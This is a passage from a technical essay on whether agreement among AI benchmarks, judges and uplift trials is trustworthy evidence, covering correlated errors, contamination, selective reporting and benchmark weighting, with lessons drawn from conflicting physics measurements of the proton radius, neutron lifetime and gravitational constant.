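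The trials and the survey compare working with AI to working without it, so they can't show whether benchmarks rank models correctly. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment that compares two models directly. METR randomly assigned participants to Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning (further training) an existing AI model. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour result of people with Opus 4.6, which makes them 1.8 times as fast.

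This design removes several of the complications in the earlier trials. Everyone has an AI model, so people's refusal to work without one is no longer a problem. Random assignment should keep skill and working habits from favouring either model on average, and because everyone does the same task, people cannot choose work that suits their model. The newer model did better, as expected from benchmark results, but the trial compared only one pair of models on one task.

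The size of the advantage is harder to compare with a benchmark. Suppose half of the eight hours goes on reading and making decisions, which neither model speeds up. To bring the total down to 4.4 hours, Fable 5 would have to help people finish the other four hours of work in 0.4 hours, ten times as fast as with Opus 4.6. If the models can speed up all of the work, Fable 5 would only have to make people 1.8 times as fast as Opus 4.6 does. The same result could therefore come from very different gaps between the models.

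The task may also have favoured Opus 4.6, which Barry found to be unusually good at optimisation problems, so Fable 5 might have a larger advantage on other programming work. But a script's speed is easy to measure, so the pilot does not show whether Fable 5's advantage would be as large on work that a person has to judge.

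## Shared errors that make evaluation methods agree

The tests compared so far often share questions, software, judges or the training practices of a few companies. Any of these can make tests agree on a wrong answer. The shared bias in the Bayesian example forced complete agreement, but real errors usually overlap only partly, and a formula from survey statistics estimates how much that overlap weakens the evidence.

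### Counting independent tests

Suppose $k$ tests measure the same thing, each with an error of variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two tests correlate at $r$. The error of their average has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\bigl(1 + (k-1)r\bigr).$$

The average of $n$ tests with independent errors would have an error variance of $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent tests:

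$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)r}.$$

Ten benchmarks whose errors have a pairwise correlation of $r = 0.5$ are equivalent to 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent benchmarks. A hundred are equivalent to 1.98, and adding more can never raise the total above $1/r = 2$.

Even a small error correlation $r$ matters for leading models. In the earlier example with two noisy benchmarks, restoring the original agreement among current models required averaging about eleven benchmarks with independent errors. If the errors correlate at 0.05, it requires about 24. If they correlate at 0.1, no number is enough, because averaging any number of such benchmarks reduces error less than averaging ten with independent errors.

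The $r$ in this formula is the correlation between the tests' errors, not between their scores. A real capability also makes scores correlate, so a high correlation of scores may be good news. Suppose a share $s$ of the variation in each benchmark's scores comes from the capability and the rest is error. The scores then correlate at

$$\rho = s + (1-s)\,r.$$

Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. Several values of $s$ and $r$ would produce it.

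| Share of variation due to the capability | Correlation of errors | Ten benchmarks count as |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 0 | 10 |
| 60% | 0.33 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 0.46 | 1.9 |
| 0% | 0.73 | 1.3 |

The scores fit every row equally well, so we need other evidence to choose between the rows. Putting 0.73 straight into the formula assumes the last row, in which there is no capability at all. To find out whether AI judges make the same errors, it is enough to compare their judgments with the right answers. Nobody has the right answer for a capability, so evaluators have to remove or change a suspected source of error and check whether the methods still agree.

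### Leaked and overlapping questions

Two tests with questions in common also share some of the error that comes from the choice of questions. If the tests are equally long and share half their questions, these errors correlate at 0.5. METR's first suite had 170 tasks and Time Horizon 1.1 has 228, with 155 in common. If a time horizon were a simple average over tasks, the errors would correlate at about 0.79, and the two suites would count as only 1.1 independent suites. The obvious check is to compare results on only the tasks the suites do not share.

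Leaked answers can make tests agree even when the tests share no questions, because a model that has memorised the answers to five benchmarks will do well on all five. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, looked for memorisation in 47 public models by comparing each model's accuracy on the original questions from four benchmarks with its accuracy on paraphrases. A model that has the skill should do about equally well on both, so a higher score on the originals suggests that it memorised the published wording.

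They first tested the method on models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated. Models trained on the test questions scored an average of 19 percentage points higher on the original wording than on paraphrases, after subtracting the same gap for a clean model, while models trained on legitimate practice questions showed no such advantage. The subtraction is needed because paraphrasing can make questions harder for every model. On HellaSwag, even clean models scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrases.

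Among the 47 public models, the rankings on original and paraphrased questions correlated at 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. The correlation was 0.972 when newly written questions replaced the paraphrases. Only 3 of the 188 combinations of model and benchmark showed a clear extra advantage in both comparisons. The method could have detected a larger problem, since one deliberately contaminated model fell 17 places on GSM8K.

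This is good evidence that leaks did not cause the agreement in order among those models, which are mostly from 2024 or earlier. It provides little evidence about agreement in value, because the method can't detect a leak that helps every model equally. Leaks may help all frontier models equally, since OpenAI found signs of leaked SWE-bench Verified problems in every model it checked.

Leaks could also make tests agree on a false rate of progress. If newer models have seen more of the answers, every leaked benchmark will show faster improvement than occurred. Xiao and Cheng tried to separate exposed models from clean ones by date, but in one dataset 9 of the 11 benchmarks had no model old enough to be clean. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) proposes a test that compares benchmarks to look for scores that rise unusually after a benchmark's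 release. It could expose a leak of one benchmark but might miss a simultaneous leak of several. New questions written after the models' training would expose either kind of leak.

### Training for the test

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a way for developers to raise scores without using any test questions. A program converts benchmark questions and a sample of training documents into lists of numbers that represent their content, then scores each document by its closeness to the questions. A classifier learns from these scores and picks similar documents from the whole collection for training. A developer who does this for ten benchmarks will raise scores on all ten together, and perhaps on others like them.

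*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) corrected for differences in how models had been prepared for the test task. After the correction, old and new models followed the same relationship between scale and accuracy. Some of the newer models' apparent improvement therefore came from better preparation, and benchmarks that reward the same preparation would agree with each other while exaggerating the improvement.

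If benchmarks agree on model rankings because some models were better prepared for the tests, preparing every model equally should reduce that agreement. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, the full study behind *One Simple Fix*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) fine-tuned every model on the same practice questions before each test. Agreement instead rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks, and the average Kendall's tau went from 0.52 to 0.76.

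Fine-tuning may have made the models alike. To test this, Zhang and colleagues measured how well the models predicted text from 2025, which none of them could have seen in training. They ranked the base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, by how well they predicted this text before fine-tuning. That ranking agreed with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, with an average tau of 0.78. Predicting new text involves no benchmark answers and no multiple-choice format, so neither can explain the agreement. For models already trained to follow instructions, the agreement was weaker, at 0.51.

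Uneven preparation therefore seems to hide more agreement than it creates. But the models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, so differences in size could account for much of the agreement that remained. The experiment also can't show how much the models' scores rose because of preparation they all shared.

Equal preparation might also change developers' behaviour. *Leaderboard Incentives* treats a leaderboard as a game between developers and proves that, with current benchmarks, the game has no stable outcome, meaning one where no developer gains by changing strategy. Under mild conditions, tuning all the models before the test gives the game exactly one stable outcome, which ranks the models by their underlying quality. But many benchmarks have no practice questions, and some companies make it hard for outsiders to fine-tune their models, so this check is hardest to run on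 the leading models.

### The same software, timings and judges

A scaffold that handles long tasks badly will hold back the same models on every suite that uses it. Human timings can cause a similar problem. If two suites time contractors who are new to the code, their horizons may agree but still be several times longer than horizons based on the maintainers' times. Evaluators can check for either problem by keeping the tasks the same and changing the scaffold or the people, as METR did when it ran five models on its old tasks with two systems.

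Scoring software can affect benchmark results as much as the skill being tested. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) examines cybersecurity benchmarks on which one principal component explains 95% of the variance. Two of them, CTI-Bench and AthenaBench, both test how well models rate the severity of software flaws and identify attackers. Yet they rank the same ten models quite differently, with a tau of 0.29 for rating severity and 0.24 for identifying attackers. They also use different rules for extracting answers, recognising alternative names and awarding marks. Scoring the same stored answers under both sets of rules would show whether the rules caused the disagreement, which the comparison alone doesn't prove. If they did, two benchmarks could also agree merely because they share the same faulty rules.

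AI judges are the best-studied shared instrument because researchers can compare their verdicts with human ones and measure $r$ directly. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Each of the 1,000 questions had labels from 100 people. *SynthAVE* (2026) tested 21 judge configurations on product information for online shops. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested which of two answers judges preferred.

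| Panel of judges | Number | Correlation of errors | Count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, five small open-weight models with two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of Kohli's questions, although independent errors would have produced fewer than one such question. The majority was right 72% of the time, while a majority of independent judges with the same accuracy would have been right about 94% of the time. Even unanimous verdicts were right only 91% of the time. Differences in question difficulty explained only 7% to 14% of the shortfall.

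Kohli counts the majority human answer as correct, so a judge would be marked wrong for avoiding a mistake that most people make. This may inflate the correlation somewhat. The concern is smaller for the other two panels only if their reference labels are better.

Judges' errors remain correlated even when the judges come from different companies. In *SynthAVE*, errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. Hossain and colleagues found that frontier judges' errors correlated about as strongly within one company (0.40) as between companies (0.42). The correlation between frontier judges and small open-weight ones was much lower, at 0.07. Adding five of these weaker judges to six frontier judges raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8 and the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. But the three frontier judges in the last row of the table reached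 93.3% alone. The formula for the effective number assumes that all judges are equally accurate, so a higher number does not guarantee a more accurate verdict.

Ignoring shared errors also makes small differences look more certain than they are. In one of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, the difference was significant in 79% of samples when the test treated every vote as separate evidence, but in 52% when it counted each question once.

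Agreement between judges does not always mean that they share errors. *RoPoLL* (2026) reports that 13 judges correlated at 0.71 on a dataset with labels written by GPT-4, but at 0.49 on two datasets with human labels or preferences. It suggests that judges trained on similar marking schemes had converged with GPT-4. However, the figures seem to be correlations between the judges' scores, and if so, the labels were not used to calculate them. The answers in the first dataset may have varied more in quality, which would make good judges agree more.

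If several benchmarks use the same judge, they will all overrate the same kinds of answers. To check for this, evaluators can ask people to mark a sample of answers from each benchmark and see whether the judge's errors favour the same models across benchmarks.

### Models that make the same mistakes

A judge can also favour models that resemble it. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used the best model from each company to mark other models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Each judge accepted wrong answers whenever it would have given the same ones, so it overrated models less accurate than itself, often by more when they came from the same company.

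Kim and colleagues measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to questions they both got wrong. Capability explains this agreement less easily than it explains agreement on right answers. On a leaderboard of 71 models, each question had three wrong options, so wrong answers would match a third of the time by chance, but they matched 60% of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. More accurate models had more mistakes in common, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

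*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found an even stronger pattern, with the models that failed a question choosing the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one of the 15.

Some of these shared mistakes may be errors in the answer key. If the key is wrong, good models will give the same correct answer and all be marked wrong. That would also help to explain why accurate models seem to err alike. Experts could check the questions on which strong models agree with each other but not with the key.

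Common training data and tempting wrong options are other likely causes of shared errors. Developers also train models on the outputs of other models, a practice called distillation, which can pass on mistakes as well as skills. Kim and colleagues found that two models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public link between the two.

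Related models also make comparisons between benchmarks look better supported than they are. The earlier threshold for ruling out chance with ten models, a correlation of about 0.65, applies only if the models are unrelated. If they are really five models with a near-copy of each, the correlation has to reach about 0.9. Evaluators can repeat the comparison with one model from each family. Zheng and Yang did something similar by keeping one model for each combination of developer and family. This doesn't remove everything the models have in common, since Kim and colleagues found that apparently unrelated models share many mistakes.

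### Choosing what to report

Suppose two equally good models take ten benchmarks, and each wins five by luck. If the first model's developer publishes only its five wins, readers will see five benchmarks that favour it. Five independent benchmarks chosen in advance would all favour it only about 3% of the time. The developer's selection produced this agreement, even though the benchmarks had no flaws and their errors were independent beforehand.

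Developers can also select among models. Singh and colleagues, cited by Kearns, reported in 2025 that selective reporting had distorted the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. They identified 27 private variants that Meta had tested there before releasing Llama 4. If 27 variants are equally good and the random error in each rating has a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average. A company that can try many variants or settings on every test will gain an advantage on all of them, so the results will agree in showing it ahead.

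Readers usually cannot tell when a developer has withheld a score. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) collected 5,371 developer-reported scores for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks, only 10.3% of the possible combinations. Most of the gaps probably have innocent explanations, but readers can't identify the others from the published scores. An outside evaluator can avoid this problem by testing every model on a list of benchmarks fixed in advance. Rerunning only the published evaluations would expose inflated results but not omitted ones.

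People who create benchmarks also decide which ones to publish. They prefer benchmarks that separate current models, and they are unlikely to trust one that ranks GPT-2 above GPT-5. Both tendencies favour new benchmarks that agree with old ones.

Publishing only the benchmarks that best match an established ranking can produce substantial agreement by chance. If a hundred candidate benchmarks each ranked ten models at random, and someone published the ten that best matched an established ranking, the published benchmarks would correlate with that ranking at about 0.57 and with one another at about 0.33. The same selection would exaggerate the agreement between real benchmarks, which are imperfect but not pure noise.

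*Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) deliberately makes a benchmark agree with a chosen ranking of models by learning how much weight to give each of 21,065 existing questions. This can be a practical way to predict a ranking that people care about, but it would be circular to cite the agreement as evidence that the ranking is right.

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) gives a good reason to select hard questions anyway. Easy questions are more likely to have leaked, so most of the useful information about leading models comes from the few that are still difficult and unseen. Selecting questions for difficulty also undermines agreement as evidence less than selecting them for a plausible ranking does. Evaluators can check for either effect by testing models that had no influence on the choice of questions. In the invented example, the correlation of 0.57 would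 fall to about zero with ten new models.

### Redundant benchmarks and related climate models

*BenchScope* uses a different count to find benchmarks that repeat each other. It takes the variances $\lambda_i$ of the principal components and calculates

$$\frac{\left(\sum \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum \lambda_i^2}.$$

The result is 1 if one component explains all the variance and $k$ if $k$ components explain equal shares of it. The four mathematics and coding benchmarks in the factor analysis example, whose components have variances of 2.8, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2, give a result of 1.9. The six scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard give 1.7. Two of them, BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro, rank the models almost identically (a correlation of 0.96), so an average of the six scores gives that ranking double weight. When *BenchScope* tried random weights for the six benchmarks, the top model changed 38% of the time.

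This count is calculated from scores rather than errors, so a low value can be good or bad. Two accurate thermometers in one room will give nearly the same readings, so they would count as one, but the second is still worth having because it would expose a fault in the first. Two thermometers with the same manufacturing defect would also count as one, but the second would be useless.

Climate scientists have a similar problem with their simulations, many of which share computer code. A simple average gives extra weight to whichever model has the most relatives. Reto Knutti and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2017, in which the weight of model $i$ is proportional to

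$$\frac{e^{-(D_i/\sigma_D)^2}}{1 + \sum_{j \neq i} e^{-(S_{ij}/\sigma_S)^2}}.$$

$D_i$ is the distance between model $i$'s results and real observations, and $S_{ij}$ is the distance between the results of models $i$ and $j$. The constants $\sigma_D$ and $\sigma_S$ set how quickly a model's weight falls as its error grows and as it becomes more similar to other models. The numerator gives more weight to models that match the observed climate, and the denominator divides the weight among models that resemble each other. If three models are identical and far from all the others, each gets a third of the weight it would get without the other two.

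Two climate models can also give similar results because both are right, and the formula would then reduce their weight. Scientists can partly guard against this by checking which models share code and by choosing $\sigma_S$ so that only very closely related models lose much weight.

*Balance of Benchmarks* weights AI benchmarks with essentially the bottom half of this formula. It measures the similarity of the benchmarks' written descriptions, not their scores, so two benchmarks do not lose weight just because a real capability makes their results agree. Lin and Lin tested it by adding four copies of a benchmark to their collection. This moved models an average of 1.95 places in the ranking with equal weights and 0.63 with the new weights. The new weights did worse than equal weights when only a quarter of the models with a score on the original benchmark also had scores on the copies. Lin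 and Lin fixed this by calculating the weights separately for each model, using only the benchmarks for which it had a reported score.

In a simulation, adding independent measurements reduced the error in a model's estimated capability, but adding copies of a benchmark did not. Related benchmarks can therefore be worth keeping. Using the whole collection instead of ten selected benchmarks improved predictions of rankings on omitted benchmarks, raising the correlation by about 0.035.

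The new weights did not predict those rankings clearly better than equal weights. In a separate set of tasks, Lin and Lin also found no clear sign that similar descriptions went with similar errors. Their method guards well against counting one benchmark several times, but it can't detect when two differently described benchmarks share a judge or a leak. AI evaluators also have no equivalent of $D_i$, because they have no observations of a model's true capability to compare the benchmarks with.

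### When the shared cause is the capability

A defender of benchmarks can reply that some of these shared causes are not errors. Training on a broad range of text and tasks makes models better at many things. If that is why benchmarks agree, they agree because the models are more capable, and removing the effect of broad training would remove what evaluators want to measure.

Zhang and colleagues' results support this reply. After equal preparation, the first principal component explained 86% of the variance in scores, up from 70%, and models with more training compute generally scored higher on it. The common pattern became stronger when one source of bias was made more equal. Compute can produce a capability, although it is not one itself.

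The same training can also produce shared errors. The more accurate models in Kim and colleagues' data shared more wrong answers, and the frontier judges in Hossain and colleagues' study were both the most accurate and the most alike in their mistakes. Identifying training as the cause of an agreement therefore doesn't settle whether that agreement is trustworthy.

A shared cause is better judged by what else it improves. Familiarity with multiple-choice questions raises scores on many benchmarks but does little for someone who wants a working program. A skill that helps with new questions, other formats and work that nobody prepared the model for is a capability, even if every developer produced it in the same way. The ability behind Zhang and colleagues' rankings has passed a fairly hard test of this kind, since it was also evident in how well models predicted unseen text.

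Agreement between tests may still reflect a broader ability than the one a benchmark is named for. If two mathematics tests agree because broad training improved the models at everything, their agreement is evidence of general capability. Showing a separate capability in mathematics would require a comparison like Campbell and Fiske's.

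## Disagreements between measurements in physics and how they were handled

Shared errors can make methods agree on a wrong answer, so a disagreement is sometimes the first sign of a mistake. Stegenga complains that scientists have no systematic way to combine conflicting evidence. Metrologists, who specialise in measurement, do have procedures for the simpler case where every result is a number in the same unit. They first test whether the results really conflict. If so, they look for the error, enlarge the stated uncertainties, or leave the question open.

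### Testing for a conflict

Physicists report a result with a standard uncertainty. If that uncertainty is right, the true value is within it about 68% of the time and within twice that distance about 95% of the time. To compare two results $x_1$ and $x_2$, with uncertainties $u_1$ and $u_2$, divide their difference by the combined uncertainty:

$$z = \frac{|x_1 - x_2|}{\sqrt{u_1^2 + u_2^2}}.$$

Suppose one scale weighs a parcel at 1,000 ± 3 grams and another at 1,010 ± 4 grams. The difference is 10 grams and the combined uncertainty is 5 grams, so $z$ is 2. If the errors are independent, a difference this large occurs by chance about 5% of the time. A $z$ of 5 occurs less than once in a million.

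For more than two results, metrologists often use a ratio that the physicist Raymond Birge proposed almost a century ago:

$$R_B = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{(x_i-\bar{x})^2}{u_i^2}}.$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average of the $n$ results, each weighted by $1/u_i^2$. The ratio should be close to 1 if the results scatter about as much as their uncertainties predict. With only two results, the ratio equals $z$.

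*A simple tool for weighted averaging of inconsistent data sets* (2024) explains that a check like this is necessary because the uncertainty of an ordinary weighted average depends on the stated uncertainties but not on how far apart the results are. The average for the parcel is 1,003.6 ± 2.4 grams, and its uncertainty would still be 2.4 grams if the second scale had read 1,100 grams. Birge's remedy is to multiply the uncertainty by the ratio, which gives ± 4.8 grams for the actual readings.

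Neither test can detect an error that all the results share. If both scales read 50 grams too high, $z$ would still be 2.

### Regnault's thermometers

In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault had to compare thermometers without knowing whether any of them was right. Makers set every thermometer to read 0 in melting ice and 100 in boiling water, but thermometers filled with different substances disagreed at other temperatures. To find out which substance expanded in proportion to temperature, he would have needed a thermometer he already trusted.

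Regnault checked whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other. Mercury thermometers did not, because different kinds of glass expand differently. When an air thermometer read 350 degrees, a mercury thermometer made of crystal glass read about 360, and one made of ordinary glass read about 354. Thermometers filled with air at different densities agreed within a few tenths of a degree, so Regnault adopted the air thermometer.

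His test could rule out bad thermometers but could not prove that the remaining ones were right, since all air thermometers might have had the same error. Lord Kelvin later defined temperature in a way that does not depend on any particular substance, and the readings of air thermometers turned out to be close to his scale. Since 2019 the kelvin has been defined by a fixed value of the Boltzmann constant.

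AI evaluators also lack a trusted reference, but they can apply Regnault's test by changing something that should not affect the results, such as the wording of the questions. If a benchmark's results do change, it is a poor check on other benchmarks.

### A wrong value for the viscosity of air

Robert Millikan measured the electron's charge by watching charged oil drops fall through air and then rise in an electric field. By 1917 he had a value of 4.774 ± 0.005 × 10⁻¹⁰ electrostatic units, or about 1.592 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs. The modern value is 1.602 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs. Millikan's value was only 0.6% too low, but that error is almost six times his stated uncertainty.

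Most of the error came from Millikan's value for the viscosity of air. He used it to calculate the size of each drop from its falling speed, then used it again to calculate the drag on the drop. The calculated charge is proportional to the viscosity to the power 1.5, so a viscosity 0.4% too low makes the charge 0.6% too low. Measuring more drops could not reduce this error, because every calculation used the same viscosity.

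Around 1930, X-ray measurements exposed an error in the electron charge obtained from oil drops. Physicists used X-rays to measure the spacing of atoms in crystals, which gave them Avogadro's number. They already knew the total charge of a mole of electrons, so they divided it by Avogadro's number to get the charge of one, about 4.80 × 10⁻¹⁰ electrostatic units. The conflict led others to measure the viscosity of air again, and with the new viscosity, the oil-drop result agreed with the X-ray result. The question is now closed because the International System of Units fixed the electron's charge exactly in 2019.

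Running more models cannot reveal an error in METR's human completion times, just as measuring more oil drops could not reveal the error in Millikan's value for the viscosity of air. When two AI evaluations conflict, or agree suspiciously well, it helps to list the inputs to each and replace any they share.

### The proton's radius

Before 2010, physicists measured the proton's radius mainly by studying the light that hydrogen atoms absorb and emit, and by firing electrons at protons to see how the electrons scattered. Both methods gave about 0.88 femtometres (a femtometre is 10⁻¹⁵ metres).

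A group in Switzerland then replaced the electron in hydrogen with a muon, a similar particle about 200 times as heavy. Miller (2026), in *The Proton Radius Puzzle*, explains that the muon orbits so much closer to the proton that the proton's size affects its energy levels 8 million times as much. The group first tuned its laser for the larger radius measured with electrons and found no signal. After adjusting the laser, the group measured a radius of 0.8418 ± 0.0007 femtometres. This differed from the recommended value from electrons, 0.8758 ± 0.0077, by 4.4 combined uncertainties. Theorists proposed new particles that would act differently on muons and electrons, but nobody found any.

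The conflict was partly exaggerated. The older hydrogen results came from 15 measurements. Analysts had treated these as independent, but most relied on the same measurement of one transition between energy levels, so Miller thinks the uncertainty of 0.0077 was probably too small. Three did not need the Rydberg constant, another input that the rest had to determine. On their own, these three gave 0.868 ± 0.022, only 1.2 combined uncertainties from the muon result.

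Physicists have since measured ordinary hydrogen much more precisely. *Sub-part-per-trillion test of the Standard Model with atomic hydrogen* (2026) reports a radius that agrees very well with the muon value. Miller lists this radius as 0.8406 ± 0.0015, averages it with six other recent results to get 0.843, and declares the puzzle solved.

The Birge ratio for those seven results is about 1.9, and random errors would scatter them this much only about 0.1% of the time. The recent hydrogen measurements therefore still conflict with one another, mostly because of a 2018 result of 0.877 and a 2022 result of 0.858. But multiplying the uncertainty of the average of all seven by 1.9 gives 0.843 ± 0.002, which agrees with the muon result and excludes 0.88. Miller's conclusion is sound, though the two high values still need an explanation.

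The scattering results are less settled. The PRad experiment reported 0.831 in 2019, below the older scattering value, and its successor started taking data in March 2026. CODATA, the committee that recommends values for physical constants, left scattering data out of its latest recommendation. In *CODATA Recommended Values of the Fundamental Physical Constants*, Mohr, Newell and colleagues (2024) explain that physicists disagree on how to analyse the data and that different analyses can give significantly different radii.

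Hydrogen spectroscopy and electron scattering have little in common, yet they agreed on a proton radius about 4% too large. Some analyses of the older scattering data give the smaller radius. The agreement was therefore weaker evidence than it seemed, because the scattering data could have agreed with either value. An AI evaluator who can fit several reasonable curves to the data should choose one before seeing the result it is supposed to confirm.

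### The neutron's lifetime

A neutron outside an atomic nucleus usually decays within about 15 minutes, into a proton, an electron and an antineutrino. In beam experiments, physicists count the protons that appear as neutrons fly past. In bottle experiments, they trap very slow neutrons and count how many are left after different times. CERN Courier's *The beam–bottle debate at PSI* (2026) gives average lifetimes of 888.1 ± 2.0 seconds from beams and 877.8 ± 0.3 seconds from bottles. The difference is about 10 seconds, or 5 times their combined uncertainty.

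The beam and bottle measurements of the neutron lifetime could both be right if they measured different things. Suppose about 1.2% of neutrons decayed into something that did not include a proton. Bottle experiments would count these neutrons as lost, but beam experiments would miss their decays and overestimate the lifetime by about 10 seconds. Physicists took this idea seriously, but according to CERN Courier, other studies have largely ruled out such decays.

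A newer beam experiment in Japan counts electrons instead of protons. *Big Bang For Your Helium Buck* (2026) gives its result as 877 seconds, with an uncertainty of about 4, which agrees with the bottle experiments. If neutrons were decaying without producing protons or electrons, this experiment should also have measured about 888 seconds. Its result is about 2.3 combined uncertainties lower, which points towards an error in the proton-counting experiments.

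The same paper also estimates the lifetime from the helium that formed just after the Big Bang, since neutrons that had already decayed could not become part of it. The result is 873 ± 6 seconds, again closer to the bottle measurements, provided that the standard account of the early universe is right. Neither check is precise enough to settle the disagreement. Physicists have also tested whether stray hydrogen molecules in the apparatus could have affected the proton count, and found that the molecules probably made little difference. As of November 2026, *Neutron lifetime puzzle and Dicke coherence in spontaneous decays* (2026) still treats the conflict as unexplained.

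Averaging the two values would be misleading. The weighted average is 878.0 ± 0.3 seconds, which looks very precise because the bottle result has nearly all the weight. Multiplying the uncertainty by the Birge ratio enlarges it to 1.5 seconds, but the beam value is still 10 seconds away. The Particle Data Group, which publishes recommended values in particle physics, keeps the two methods separate. Its page *n MEAN LIFE* averages eight bottle results, reports separately how adding the best beam result would change the answer, and directs readers to a discussion of the conflict.

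Averaging can hide disagreements even more in AI evaluation than in physics. If a model has a time horizon of 100 minutes on one suite and one minute on another, the geometric mean is 10 minutes, which doesn't describe its performance on either. Before averaging, evaluators should ask whether the two suites measure the same quantity and, if they are supposed to, why their results differ.

Measurements of the Hubble constant, the present rate at which the universe expands, disagree. Those based on relatively nearby objects give about 73 kilometres per second per megaparsec, while those based on radiation from the early universe give about 67. The second figure depends on a model of how the universe developed, so the disagreement could come from an error in the model even if the observations are right. *Big Bang For Your Helium Buck* tests several changes to the model and finds that none comes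 close to removing the disagreement. AI researchers also rely on a model when they convert an index score into hours, so a mismatch with a directly measured horizon could come from the conversion.

### The gravitational constant

The gravitational constant, G, sets the strength of gravity. Physicists usually measure it with a torsion balance, in which heavy weights attract lighter ones hanging from a thin fibre, twisting the fibre. The forces are tiny, and after more than two centuries the results still conflict, including some of the most precise.

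| Result | G (× 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻²) |
|---|---|
| International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), France, 2014 | 6.67554 ± 0.00016 |
| JILA, United States, 2018 | 6.67260 ± 0.00025 |
| Huazhong University, China, 2018, one method | 6.67418 ± 0.00008 |
| Huazhong University, China, 2018, another method | 6.67448 ± 0.00008 |
| NIST, United States, 2026 | 6.67387 ± 0.00038 |
| CODATA's recommended value | 6.67430 ± 0.00015 |

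The French and JILA results differ by about 10 combined uncertainties, and even the two from Huazhong University differ by 2.7. CODATA uses 16 results published up to 2018. *Shades of Dark Uncertainty and Consensus Value* (2019) calculates a Birge ratio of 3.6 for them, meaning they scatter 3.6 times as much as their stated uncertainties predict.

CODATA multiplied every uncertainty by 3.9 rather than choosing one result as correct. That factor was just large enough to bring each result within two of its enlarged uncertainties of the average. Mohr and colleagues explain that six of the results had so little weight that CODATA might have dropped them in the past, but it kept them so that the recommended value would reflect all the data. A single factor has the drawback of treating the best and worst experiments alike, and it doesn't help find the cause of the disagreement.

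To find out why measurements of the gravitational constant disagreed, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology repeated a French experiment that had given one of the highest values. Stephan Schlamminger, the physicist who led the work, worried about unconsciously steering his result towards the French one, so a colleague altered some of the recorded masses by a secret amount. In 2022 Schlamminger was about to learn that amount but stopped when he realised he had overlooked an effect of air pressure. He learned it in 2024, and his result was about one part in 4,000 lower than the French value.

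Refractor's *10-year experiment reveals why gravity is so hard to measure* reports that NIST used the original French apparatus and found that air left in the vacuum chamber exerts a small force that earlier experiments had not accounted for. Schlamminger says it is too early to blame this force for the disagreements. The NIST and French results differ by about 4 times their combined uncertainty if their errors are independent. But because both experiments used the same apparatus, they should share some errors, which cancel out of the difference, so the conflict is probably worse.

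NIST also measured the gravitational constant, G, in two ways, by letting the balance twist and by using an electric force to hold it still. It used copper weights first and then lighter sapphire ones. The two methods differed by about 57 parts per million with copper and 150 with sapphire. *Covariance scaling and a dual-mode torque diagnostic* (Kumar, 2026) shows that a constant unwanted torque fits this pattern well. An error of a fixed percentage does not, because it would have affected both materials equally. This narrows the possible causes but does not identify which method was wrong.

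AI evaluators could use the same approach by checking whether the ratio between two suites' results is the same for weak and strong models. A constant error in the human times would produce the same ratio for every model, so a ratio that varies must have another cause.

The value of G is still unsettled, though the NIST result is only about one combined uncertainty from CODATA's value. Terry Quinn, the French study's first author, told Scientific American that the recommended value is currently good enough for most purposes (*One scientist's 10-year quest to calculate the strength of gravity*).

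### Two routes to the kilogram

Until 2019 the kilogram was the mass of a metal cylinder kept near Paris. Metrologists wanted to define it through a constant of nature instead, and they had two ways to measure the relevant constants. A Kibble balance compares an object's weight with an electromagnetic force and gives the Planck constant, which relates a particle's energy to its frequency. The other method counts the atoms in an almost perfect silicon sphere and gives Avogadro's number. A well-tested equation links the two constants, so metrologists could compare the results.

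In 2011, two methods of measuring the Planck constant disagreed. The best Kibble balance gave (6.62606891 ± 0.00000024) × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds, while measurements of a silicon sphere gave (6.62607009 ± 0.00000020) × 10⁻³⁴. The difference was less than two parts in ten million, but it was almost four times their combined uncertainty. Choosing either value could have built an error into the new definition of the kilogram.

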